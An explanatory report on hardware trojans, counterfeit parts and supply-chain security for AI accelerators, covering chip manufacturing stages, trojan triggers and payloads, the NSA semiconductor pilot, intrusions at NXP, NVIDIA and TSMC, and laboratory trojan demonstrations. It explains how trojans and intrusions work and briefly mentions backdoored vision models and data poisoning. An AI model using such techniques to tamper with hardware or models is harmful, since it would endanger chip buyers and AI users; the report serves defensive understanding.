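# Hardware Trojans, Counterfeit Chips and the Security of AI Compute

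## How chips are made and where they can be tampered with

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, often billions of them, wired together into logic and memory. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are the data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), which NVIDIA and AMD sell, and Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). The firm whose name is on the product designs the chip, usually with some licensed parts, and pays other firms to manufacture, package, test and assemble it. Any of those firms, or an intruder inside one of them, could in principle change the chip or replace it with a different one.

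Tampering is a different risk from loss of supply, where a war, export ban or shortage keeps chips from arriving, and from theft of designs, where a rival copies the work. With tampering, the chips arrive on time, but some of them are not what the buyer ordered. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise treats uncertain availability, theft of intellectual property, counterfeiting and trojan insertion as different risks. They also need different remedies. A domestic factory protects against a blockade, but not against a malicious circuit that came in with a licensed design. The other two problems can still make tampering easier, because an attacker with a stolen design can see where a change would do most harm, and buyers facing a shortage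 turn to sellers they do not know. US concern about tampering is high enough that Congress created a semiconductor pilot program at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency.

### Trojans, and what is not a trojan

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does, such as leaking a key, corrupting a result or disabling the chip. Attackers choose a rare trigger so that testing does not activate the trojan.

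*AdaTest* (2022), a paper on detecting trojans, illustrates the idea with two logic gates. The trigger is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. The payload is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Suppose the XOR gate sits in the path of an ordinary signal, such as one bit of a multiplication result, and takes its second input from the AND gate. The bit passes through unchanged while the AND gate outputs 0, but is inverted when the AND gate outputs 1, which makes the product wrong.

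The attacker chooses the AND gate's inputs. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), a survey, describes a "time bomb" in which a counter sets off the trojan on reaching 2^k − 1, the largest number k binary digits can hold. At that value every digit is 1, which is the condition an AND gate detects. At a billion ticks a second, a 32-digit counter reaches that value in about 4.3 seconds, so a tester could easily trigger the trojan by accident. A 50-digit counter takes about 13 days, provided nobody restarts the chip first. One tick after the trigger, the counter rolls over to zero and the multiplier is correct again.

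Staying hidden takes more than a rare trigger. *AdaTest* adds that the attacker will keep the extra gates off the chip's critical path, the slowest chain of logic, which limits how fast the chip can run. A delay there would show up in measurements.

Some other problems look like tampering from the outside, the most ordinary being accidental flaws. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) points out that designers can create information leaks without meaning to, and an investigator holding the chip may have no way to tell a mistake from a deliberate change. A chip's own designer can also add a backdoor, which is a hidden way to gain access to a system or change its behavior. The finished chip then matches its blueprint, so comparing the two won't reveal the backdoor.

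AI researchers use the word "backdoor" differently, to mean a hidden response that a model has learned to give to a chosen input. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, reproduce a well-known case in which a vision model reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign has a yellow square on it. The fault is in the model's learned weights, not in the chip's circuits, so it remains whatever hardware the model runs on.

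Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device, which starts it up and manages it. A firmware implant is a malicious change to that software. Because the implant doesn't alter the silicon, the owner can sometimes remove it by reinstalling a clean copy of the firmware, but no patch can remove transistors from a chip. An attacker also needs far less access to change firmware than to change silicon, so it helps to keep the word "trojan" for changes to a chip's circuitry. Rekhi and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include malicious changes to firmware and circuit boards.

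A counterfeit part is one sold as something it is not. It may be recycled, relabeled, cloned, overproduced or out of specification. Counterfeiters usually want money, so they want the part to work at least until they are paid. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* calls counterfeits the most common hazard of an untrustworthy electronics supply chain.

### From requirements to layout

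Rekhi and colleagues divide a chip's life into eight stages (concept, design, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning, deployment and use, end of life) and note that no standard list exists. Dividing the early stages further is useful for an accelerator, because the people involved see very different things.

Customers, planners, finance staff and engineers begin by setting a chip's requirements, which define what it is for and which protections it will have. No one can add circuitry at this stage, but someone who can edit the requirements could leave a debugging port open or drop a check on firmware. An attacker needs access to the documents or influence over the people who write them, and the result looks like an ordinary engineering trade-off. Design requirements are among the 18 categories of compromise in the threat catalog the NSA released in August 2026, according to IC News'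 *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for one purpose.

Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level code, which describes how data moves between storage elements on each tick of the clock. At this stage they can read and change nearly everything about the chip's behavior. An attacker needs an employee's cooperation or a stolen login, plus a change that gets past the colleagues who review the code. The number of insiders is large. NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal year 2026 lists about 31,000 people in research and development. Many of them never work on chip design, since more than half of the company's engineers work on software, but a company that size cannot rely on its staff all knowing one another.

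Much of the code in a chip design comes from other companies. Third-party IP (intellectual property) is a ready-made circuit design, such as a memory interface, that one company licenses to another for use in its chip. The vendor knows its own block thoroughly but knows little about the rest of the chip. How much the buyer can check depends on how the block is delivered. "Soft" IP arrives as readable code, "firm" IP as a list of connected gates, and "hard" IP as finished transistor geometry. An attacker at the vendor needs no access to the chip designer but has to wait for the right customer to license the block. However, one infected block can go into many products. The *Information Flow Tracking* survey concludes from this that the earlier a trojan enters, the wider it spreads and the less the attack costs.

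Electronic design automation (EDA) software, from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, turns a chip's source code into gates and arranges them into a physical layout. Few engineers read its output line by line, because there are billions of transistors. A corrupted tool could therefore add circuitry that appears nowhere in the source code. The attacker would have to get the altered tool onto the designer's machines, make it recognize the right chip, and get past the separate programs that check whether the gates still match the code. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) cites researchers who inserted trojans at various stages of the EDA flow, so such insertion works at least in the laboratory.

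Test circuits go in during the same phase. They let a tester set and read values deep inside the chip, which also makes them a convenient place to hide a trojan. Some designers outsource these circuits, and for that reason *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* lists the outside test vendor as a possible source of trojans.

Some accelerator designers outsource more than test circuits. Google pays supply partners such as Broadcom for its TPUs, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. If such a partner turns the customer's logic into a layout, the partner's staff and networks have almost the same access to the chip's design as the customer's.

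### At the foundry

A foundry is a factory that manufactures chips designed by other companies, and designers that own no factory are called "fabless". *SALSy* (2023), a paper on tamper-resistant layouts, states that the design team has no control over a chip once it goes to fabrication.

The foundry, or a specialist mask shop, first turns the layout into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Lithography machines print those patterns onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that yields many chips, while other machines etch and deposit material, and the process repeats layer by layer. Every chip printed from an altered mask carries the alteration. Mask makers see the geometry of every layer they produce, but they do not receive the source code or an explanation of what each region does. An attacker among them has to work out a region's function from its shapes, design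 a change that obeys the manufacturing rules, and keep the affected masks consistent. An attacker who already has stolen source code can skip most of the first task, and design theft helps tampering most at this stage.

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) sorts the ways a foundry can tamper with a chip into adding, substituting and removing components. Adding components is the hardest because the attacker must find room for them, wire them together, and run a wire to, or close to, a security-critical signal in the original design. Layouts usually have some empty space, and defenders try to leave as little of it as possible where an attacker could use it.

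Process engineers can also tamper with a chip without changing its circuit diagram. They can make a wire thinner or a transistor weaker, so that the chip fails under heavy use or leaks a signal. Researchers call this a parametric trojan, in contrast to a functional trojan, which adds or deletes gates or transistors. An attacker in the factory would need control of process settings and a good idea of which few structures to weaken. A careless change would lower the yield, the share of chips that work, which foundries watch closely.

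Making an accelerator takes weeks, which gives an attacker some time to tamper with it. Epoch AI estimates that foundries fabricate the chip's logic about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before.

Ideally, defenders compare finished chips with a golden reference, a chip or layout known to be clean. If someone altered the masks, no clean chip exists, and the layout file is the only reference left. Checking a chip against that file requires photographing its silicon layer by layer, which destroys the chip.

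### Testing, packaging and memory

Testing firms, or the foundry itself, run patterns of inputs through each chip and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Testers cannot add a transistor, and Rekhi and colleagues do not list testing among the stages where a trojan can enter. They still call it security-critical, because a corrupted test stage lets bad chips through. To corrupt it, an attacker would need to control the test program or the records of which chips passed. A counterfeiter with the same access could sell the rejected chips.

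Packaging used to mean putting a chip in a protective case with metal contacts, but for accelerators it has become a manufacturing stage of its own. An accelerator package holds several dies, which are single pieces of finished silicon. Logic dies do the computing, and stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit next to them. All of these are mounted on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that links them more densely than a circuit board could. The usual method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), a technology of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

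The number of pieces in a package is growing. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom product that combines four compute dies, one input-output die and six HBM modules. Each of these has its own designers and production line. The memory also contains logic, because each HBM stack has a base die at the bottom that handles its connections. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that Samsung's foundry business makes some of these base dies.

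The NIST paper's rule that trojans can enter a chip only before packaging seems right for a single die. A package with a dozen parts from several suppliers complicates the rule, because the buyer has to trust every die's history and someone could swap a die during packaging. A swap would be hard because the packaging firm sees the dies and their connection points but not their internal logic, and an attacker there would need a substitute that fits thousands of tiny contacts and behaves correctly under test. Making one would require a cooperative foundry.

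In the next step, provisioning, someone loads the finished chip with its settings and secrets, including cryptographic keys. Whoever runs this step can see those keys unless the equipment hides them. An attacker with a copy of the keys could impersonate the chip or decrypt the data it protects without inserting a trojan.

### From the board to the rack

Contract manufacturers mount the package on a circuit board with power regulators, network chips and a small management processor. NVIDIA names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its final products. Their staff can see every component on the board and could add or swap one. They would need a working substitute part and a way past inspection, but many more people could manage that than could tamper with a chip inside a foundry. However, an added part can only access signals that cross the board, not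 those inside the chip.

An attacker can change firmware at the factory, in transit or years later through an update. Most modern devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, so the attacker wants either the signing key or a flaw in the check. The attacker does not need physical access if the update arrives over a network.

Accelerators then pass through server makers, system integrators and distributors. Customers often receive a whole rack, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell system with 36 central processors and 72 GPUs. Anyone with custody along the way could open a crate and swap a board. Regulation can add stops to the route. For example, NVIDIA's US license to ship small numbers of its H200 chips to certain Chinese customers requires an inspection in the United States first.

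The owner discards the hardware after some years. Rekhi and colleagues note that old chips, which have poorer quality and performance, often end up in new equipment, and this is one source of counterfeits. Reselling them takes hardly any technical skill.

### How researchers classify trojans

*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* and the *Information Flow Tracking* survey describe a trojan by the same five attributes: the phase when someone inserted it, its level of abstraction, its trigger, its payload and its location on the chip. The level of abstraction is the form of the design that the attacker edited, which can be anything from a system diagram or source code down to gates, transistors or physical geometry.

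Triggers differ most in where the signal comes from. An internal trigger depends on the chip's own state. It is combinational if it fires on one particular combination of signals, and sequential if it fires after a series of events in the right order or after a certain count. An external trigger responds to something outside the chip, such as a radio signal or a special input. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on, such as a wire thinned so that it wears out early. Trojans can produce wrong outputs, leak secrets, slow the chip, make it fail early or shut it down.

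The counter from the earlier example could be classified as a Trojan inserted in the design phase through third-party IP, written at register-transfer level and located in a multiplier, with an internal sequential trigger and a payload that corrupts one bit. Changing one of these attributes changes the defender's problem. If a foundry had added the same counter, a code review would not reveal it, but comparing the silicon with the layout might. If the counter came with the licensed code, the silicon would match the layout, and only close examination of the code or a lucky test could reveal it.

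### Which position is strongest

Rekhi and colleagues tried to rank the attackers. They gave a threat score of 10 to a malicious designer, integrator and manufacturer working together, then removed members of the group. (The integrator combines the designer's own circuits with those from third parties.) The score fell to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so the designer ranks as more dangerous than the manufacturer. They reason that designers know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where inspectors are more likely to find it.

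The scores are judgments, and Rekhi and colleagues say that they rank attackers without showing how much worse one is than another. Their case against the manufacturer also relies on trojans that add hardware. A foundry that removes a component or weakens a transistor leaves no added hardware to find, and the ranking might be different for such attacks. The ranking also considers ability but not motive. A company that sells accelerators has a strong incentive to keep its own product free of trojans, so the realistic danger at the design stage is probably a single employee or an intruder, who has to hide from colleagues as well as customers.

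Hardware assurance is justified confidence that a chip does what it should and nothing an adversary added. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of hardware assurance for custom microelectronic components. These include ASICs and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. An attacker who can replace an FPGA's configuration file can tamper with its logic without access to a foundry. NSA defines custom components by their custom or configurable function, so the category fits a TPU better than a GPU sold from a catalog.

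### How few firms are involved

A handful of companies carry out most of the steps above for AI accelerators. According to *AI Chip Sales*, chips designed by NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's chips alone provide over 60%.

Fabrication is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced-node manufacturing, which uses the most recent generations of production technology. TrendForce puts TSMC's share of the foundry market for all kinds of chips at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. TSMC also essentially controls CoWoS capacity. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their rounded shares of that market in the same quarter as 50%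 for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. NVIDIA buys from all three.

AI chip production is concentrated at a few sites, which makes it easier to guard, and the sites' owners can afford to guard them well. But a successful intruder at one of them could tamper with a large part of the world's AI hardware, and a buyer who distrusts the supplier has almost no other supplier to turn to.

The steps also differ in how much of their output is AI hardware. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. (Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives 80–85% for CoWoS once TSMC had expanded its capacity.) The rest of the advanced logic goes into phones, personal computers and network equipment. An attacker targeting AI chips would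 therefore have to pick out the right masks and wafers at the foundry, but would have little need to do so on a CoWoS line, where nearly everything is AI hardware.

Shortages are loosening this structure slightly. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reports that tight capacity at TSMC is pushing work to other foundries, assembly and testing companies, and overseas factories. Chen writes about business, not security, but each new contractor brings its own staff, networks and subcontractors, which the designer has to vet while customers are waiting for chips.

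## The NSA semiconductor pilot and break-ins at chip companies

An intruder on a chip company's network may be able to tamper with its chips, and the NSA semiconductor pilot is meant to keep such intruders out. Congress created the pilot in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2024. The President signed the act, a yearly law that sets US defense policy, on December 22, 2023, according to the White House's *Bill Signed* (2023).

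The pilot covers companies' cybersecurity and does not involve searching chips for trojans, so its relevance to tampering depends on whether a break-in at a chip company can lead to an altered chip. Hackers have stolen chip designs several times and malware has stopped factories, but there is no publicly known case of an intruder changing a chip's design.

### What section 1513 covers

Section 1513 creates a pilot program to assess whether the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center can improve the cybersecurity of the semiconductor supply chain. GovWin's *Key Defense Cybersecurity Provisions in the FY 2024 NDAA* (2024) lists the production steps the pilot covers as design, manufacturing, assembly, packaging and testing. In the chip industry, "assembly" usually means mounting a die in its package, so the list probably excludes building circuit boards and servers. It also does not include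 firmware updates, distributors or resellers.

*Opportunities Abound in New National Defense Authorization Act*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes the pilot's purpose as preventing intellectual property theft and disruption from cyberattacks. Neither aim is about altered chips, though better security at a design company would make tampering harder as a side effect.

The provision started in the Senate. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists it in the Senate's version of the act but not in the House's. CSET describes it as an order to report to Congress on feasibility. However, the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee introduced in July 2023, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), already requires the Secretary of Defense to establish a pilot program. The confusion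 is understandable because the pilot is meant to find out whether the idea is feasible, and its main required output is a series of briefings.

The Senate bill is also more detailed than the published summaries of the final law. To take part, a company has to meet two conditions:

- It directly supports the manufacture, packaging and assembly of semiconductors within the United States.
- It provides semiconductor components for the Defense Department, for defense contractors or for national security systems, which are government systems for purposes such as intelligence and military command.

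These conditions would exclude most of the companies that make AI accelerators. TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan. Its Arizona factories could qualify if some of their chips go to defense customers, but the pilot would not cover an intrusion in Taiwan. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. A fabless company such as NVIDIA, which designs chips in California and has them made in Taiwan, might not qualify either, because the eligibility rule mentions only manufacture, packaging and assembly, even though the pilot's scope includes chip design.

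The Senate text permits the Center to "collaborate" with these companies but lists no services and grants no power to inspect or penalize them. The Secretary must recommend ways to increase participation, so the drafters evidently expected companies to join voluntarily and worried that too few would. The first annual briefing must assess the resources the pilot needs, so the drafters had not settled the budget.

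Under the Senate's timetable, the first briefing to Congress was due within a year of the law's enactment, by December 22, 2024, with further briefings every year. The pilot would end after four years, on December 22, 2027. Each briefing goes to the armed services and intelligence committees and must cover the challenges so far, including any concerns chip companies have raised, and whether it makes sense to extend or expand the pilot.

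As of December 2026, neither the NSA nor the Defense Department appears to have published findings from the pilot, a list of participants or a count of the attacks it helped to stop. This isn't evidence that the pilot failed, since the Senate text requires briefings to committees but not a public report, and companies rarely want to advertise that they needed help. Without public results, however, outsiders cannot judge whether the pilot has made any chip company more secure.

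The House Armed Services Committee did consider the chips themselves in a report that accompanied the act. It told the Defense Department to propose two changes, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog of the law firm Covington. By fiscal year 2026, every new silicon device the department acquired would be rigorously tested for design vulnerabilities before production. Contractors would also certify that they had analyzed their chip designs for points of access "that could be subject to unauthorized manipulation". These checks would be much closer to a search for trojans than anything in section 1513. But committee reports do not have the force of law, and the committee asked only for proposals, which the department could make without adopting them.

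### What the Center already offers

The NSA works with private companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, mostly on unclassified matters. The center already offers free services to companies that have a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's nonpublic information, so a chip company that supplies the military could get help without the pilot. The pilot probably adds attention to problems specific to the chip industry, and perhaps access for suppliers further down the supply chain.

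One of the services is a filter on the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to turn a website's name into a network address. If malware on a company's computer looks up a known malicious address, the filter blocks the connection. Another service scans the company's internet-facing equipment and reports weaknesses that an attacker could find the same way. The Center also shares threat intelligence, including technical signs of intrusion that the NSA has learned from its own spying or from other companies.

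All of these measures help keep intruders out or find them sooner, but none would detect an employee who uses a valid login to add a few malicious lines to a chip's source code.

### Thefts of chip designs

The longest publicly known compromise of a major chip company happened at NXP, a Dutch company whose chips go into cars, bank cards, passports and phones. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that hackers had been inside NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. They started with employees' account details from earlier leaks at other companies, guessed passwords, and got around the second login step by changing the phone numbers linked to accounts. They returned every few weeks to look for new material and copied it out through cloud storage services. According to NRC, the stolen material included chip designs. NXP acknowledged that intellectual property had been stolen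 but said the theft had not caused material damage.

NRC named the intruders as Chimera, a group that security researchers link to China. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft had described the same group in 2020, after investigating break-ins at Taiwanese chip companies in 2018 and 2019. CyCraft counted at least seven victims and found that the intruders were after chip designs, source code and software development kits. The group planted a master password in the memory of the server that checks logins. This let the attackers log in as any employee, while the employee's normal password continued to work.

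This technique makes the Chimera break-ins more relevant to tampering than most. Someone who can log in as any employee can presumably log in as a design engineer and do whatever that engineer's account allows. CyCraft reported theft but did not report that the group had changed any designs.

The 2022 theft at NVIDIA was shorter and much more public. NVIDIA learned of the break-in on February 23 and confirmed that the attackers had taken employee credentials and proprietary information. Lapsus$, a loose extortion group, said it had had access for about a week and had copied a terabyte of data. It then published some of the data, including source code for NVIDIA's graphics software, and demanded that the company remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. In August 2023, a London jury found that two British teenagers from the group had taken part in its attacks.

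The data also included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which let a computer check that software came from NVIDIA. Both had expired, but Windows would still accept some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to a theft that led to tampering, though no one has reported changes to NVIDIA's own drivers, firmware or chips. A stolen key for signing accelerator firmware would be more serious, because an attacker could use it to install altered firmware on real hardware.

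Attackers have remained interested in the industry. In July 2025, the security company Proofpoint reported that at least three groups aligned with the Chinese state had sent phishing emails to Taiwanese chip organizations between March and June of that year. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening malware or revealing a password. One group wrote to recruiters from hacked university email accounts, posing as graduate students looking for jobs. Another posed as an investment firm and wrote to financial analysts who follow the Taiwanese chip industry. The targets also included companies that design, manufacture and test chips, as well as equipment suppliers. The emails Proofpoint saw are good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but they don't show that any break-in succeeded, and no list of stolen material has come out.

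Insiders can steal a chip company's secrets without breaking in. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over the theft of trade secrets about the company's 2-nanometer process, its most advanced at the time. One of them had moved to Tokyo Electron, which sells chipmaking equipment, and prosecutors said the aim was to help that company win more of TSMC's business. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center's services would do little to stop theft by insiders.

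### Shutdowns at factories and suppliers

The best-known factory shutdown was an accident. On August 3, 2018, TSMC connected a new tool to its network after a mistake during software installation, and a virus on the tool spread to other machines in its Taiwanese factories. The company identified the virus as a variant of WannaCry, which had spread around the world in 2017 through unpatched Windows computers. TSMC had restored about 80% of the affected tools by August 5 and expected to restore the rest the next day. The shutdown cost the company about NT$2.6 billion, or roughly $85 million. The United States blames North Korea for WannaCry, but TSMC did not believe it had been targeted and said that no confidential information had leaked.

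WannaCry is relevant to tampering because it reached computers that control chipmaking equipment, which are usually well separated from the internet, and it got there through a supplier. An attacker who wanted to change process settings would need to reach the same machines, but would also need to know what the settings do, change a few of them slightly, and avoid attracting attention. Engineers noticed WannaCry within hours because it made the machines crash.

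In August 2024, a cyberattack disrupted production at the US chipmaker Microchip Technology. Microchip found suspicious activity on August 17 and soon reported that some of its factories were running below normal levels. By early September it had restored its critical systems and most of its operations. The intruders had taken employee contact information and some scrambled passwords. Play, a ransomware group that locks up victims' data until they pay, claimed responsibility. Microchip manufactures in the United States and has many defense customers, so it seems to be the kind of company that the Senate wanted in the pilot.

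An attack on a supplier can also harm companies whose own networks are secure. In February 2023, ransomware hit MKS Instruments, which makes components for chipmaking machines. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of those machines, then warned that a cyberattack on a supplier would reduce its own sales that quarter by about $250 million.

Shutdowns like these are more a supply problem than a tampering problem, because stopping a factory reveals the intrusion at once and an attacker who wants to plant a trojan needs production to continue as normal. Both kinds of attack start with getting into the network, so a defense that works against ransomware groups should also stop some spies.

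### Could the thieves have altered the designs?

An attacker can study a stolen chip design for months without any risk of discovery and learn where a change would do the most harm. People sometimes argue that hackers who were able to steal a design could also have altered it, and this partly supports them.

But altering a design also requires several things that theft does not.

The first is permission to change the design. A thief only needs to read the files, and many more accounts can do that than can change them. Engineers keep chip source code in a version control system, which records each change and the account that made it. An intruder has to change the master copy from which the company will build the chip, not just a copy on someone's laptop, and the change has to appear to come from someone with a reason to make it. Chimera's master password might have solved part of this problem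 if the same logins also controlled the design systems.

An intruder who wants to alter a chip through its source code also has to do so before tape-out, when the design team sends the finished layout to the foundry. Later changes have no effect on chips made from that layout, although they might get into a later version. An intruder who is present for a week, as Lapsus$ said it was, would need luck to be there at the right time. One who stays for more than two years, as at NXP, has time to follow a chip through much of its development.

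The change then has to pass the company's own checks. Before tape-out, engineers run a huge number of simulated tests on the design and use separate programs to confirm that the layout still matches the source code. These checks are designed to find mistakes, not sabotage, so a trojan with a rare trigger could pass them. But the attacker cannot easily test the trojan against them in advance, because a stolen copy of the design may not include the company's full set of tests. Other engineers may also accidentally break or discover the trojan when they rewrite the code around it.

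A foundry receives a chip design as finished geometry, so an intruder there would have to alter the files that define the masks or the settings of individual machines. The TSMC incident suggests that malware can reach some of those machines, but not that anyone could use them to make a working change to a circuit.

None of the break-ins described above is publicly known to have involved these further steps, but intruders did take them in a well-known software case. Hackers entered the network of SolarWinds, a US maker of network management software, by September 2019. They first inserted harmless test code into its main product, and from early 2020 they inserted a backdoor. They did this by altering the build process, which turns source code into a finished product. Their malware swapped in a modified file during the build and restored the original afterward, so programmers who read the source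 code saw nothing wrong. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates before the security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The SolarWinds attack is similar to an attack on EDA software because both target the process that turns source code into a product few people read. It shows that at least one state was willing to alter a product after breaking in when the reward was large enough, and was patient enough to practice first. Chips are harder to alter this way because they take much longer to reach customers, and the attacker can't deliver a new version through a quick update from the chip's maker.

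The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for chips than it would be for software. Once FireEye suspected the SolarWinds software, its analysts could take apart a copy of the update. Imaging a suspect chip is much harder, and it would find nothing if intruders had altered the chip's source code, because the silicon would still match its layout.

My reading of the record would be too strong if it treated that uncertainty as evidence of hidden trojans.

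Spies who only want to steal designs have a good reason not to alter them, because every change creates a record that might expose an operation that is already working. A company that discovers a break-in can also compare its current source code with backups from before the intrusion. This is much easier than examining silicon, but companies rarely disclose whether they have done it.

### How far the pilot's methods would have helped

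A DNS filter like the Center's would have had trouble stopping the theft at NXP, because the intruders sent the data to popular cloud services that no company's filter would treat as malicious. The Center's shared intelligence might have worked better, because the same group was attacking Taiwanese chip companies during the same years, and a warning with details of its methods could have given NXP's staff something to look for.

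Scanning for exposed equipment and blocking known malicious addresses are sensible defenses against ransomware, but Microchip has not published enough detail to show whether either would have prevented its shutdown. Neither would have prevented TSMC's shutdown, because the virus arrived on a new machine and spread inside the factory network. The remedy there was to scan new equipment before connecting it.

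### The NIST and SEMI profile

A civilian project deals with this kind of factory problem more directly. The cybersecurity consortium of SEMI, the trade association for companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, is working with NIST on a profile for semiconductor manufacturing, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Consortium to Develop Cybersecurity Strategy and Roadmap for the Semiconductor Industry*. The profile is based on version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes that any organization can use, grouped into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile selects and ranks the outcomes that matter most to one industry. NIST published a draft of the semiconductor profile in February 2025.

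Any chip company, including a foundry in Taiwan or a memory maker in South Korea, can follow the profile without a defense contract. This makes it a better fit than the pilot for the companies that produce AI accelerators. But the profile is voluntary and doesn't include the NSA's intelligence about particular attackers. A company can also follow it on paper without becoming much more secure.

Buyers can make voluntary standards more effective by putting them into contracts. After the 2018 shutdown, TSMC helped develop SEMI E187, a cybersecurity standard for factory equipment, and began asking its suppliers to meet it. Suppliers have a strong reason to comply because TSMC is the world's largest foundry. The standard covers areas such as operating system support and malware protection, so it addresses how the virus got in, but it would not reveal a trojan in a chip design.

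### Later defense acts

Two later defense acts contain provisions on hardware testing and AI security, though neither appears to extend the pilot.

The act for fiscal year 2025 wrote the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a Defense Department body that coordinates expertise on software and hardware security, into permanent law. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a revised charter within 180 days that directs the center to set guidelines for better tools to test hardware for vulnerabilities and to protect it. Congress first ordered such a federation in December 2013, so the 2025 act mostly strengthened an existing arrangement. Unlike the pilot, which concerns the networks of hardware makers, the center concerns the hardware that the military buys.

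The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has its own section 1513, and it is easy to confuse with the one that created the pilot. Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program* reproduces the text. The newer section orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework has to cover insider threats, theft, tampering, and supply chain risks "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". (Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns.)

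The newer section also has more force than the pilot because the Secretary must change the department's purchasing rules, or do something similar, to make contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department follow the framework. The framework gives priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. But the Secretary must also weigh the benefits against slowing AI development, which gives contractors an argument against expensive requirements.

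It is less clear whether these rules will cover accelerators. The section covers AI systems and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying them, but its examples are source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software, none of which is hardware. The list is not exhaustive, though, and a rule about counterfeit parts would make little sense if it ignored chips. The department could reasonably require a company that hosts military AI to show where its accelerators came from, or it could write a framework almost entirely about software. The Secretary had to update Congress on the work by mid-June 2026.

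Section 1532 of the same act orders the department to remove from its systems AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by companies linked to the investment firm High Flyer. Contractors may not use this AI in their work for the department, although the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing. The ban applies to AI models and applications regardless of which chips they run on. A separate ban on federal purchases of certain Chinese semiconductors is due to take effect on December 23, 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Chips on the Table* (2024).

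Under the Senate's timetable, the pilot would end one day before that ban begins. The last three defense acts became law between December 18 and December 23, so Congress could easily miss the deadline if it waits for the fiscal year 2028 act to extend the pilot.

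## Laboratory demonstrations of hardware trojans

Nearly all public knowledge of working trojans comes from researchers who built their own, because no one has publicly confirmed a case of an intruder altering a chip's design. Most of these researchers attacked small open-source processors or encryption circuits, which they could change without anyone's permission. Their experiments are good evidence of what a trojan can do and how small it can be, but much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to get one into a commercial chip.

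### A processor with a hidden login

The earliest trojans could each do only one thing. IBM researchers, for example, simulated a circuit of 406 gates that could only leak the key from one kind of encryption hardware. In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues described a more flexible design in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*. They added a small amount of circuitry that opens a processor to attack and left the attack itself to software, which is much easier to write and change than hardware.

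King and colleagues assumed an attacker who could edit a chip's source code, such as a dishonest employee or a supplier of third-party IP. They altered the code of the Leon3, an open-source processor, and ran Linux on the modified design. They used an FPGA, so they did not need a foundry.

One version added 959 gates to a processor of about 1.79 million, an increase of 0.05%. The extra gates check the data passing through the processor for a particular sequence of bytes. When the sequence appears, the processor stops enforcing memory protection, which normally keeps a program away from the operating system's data. An ordinary program can then give itself full control of the machine. However, the attacker must first get that program onto the machine, where the owner might find it.

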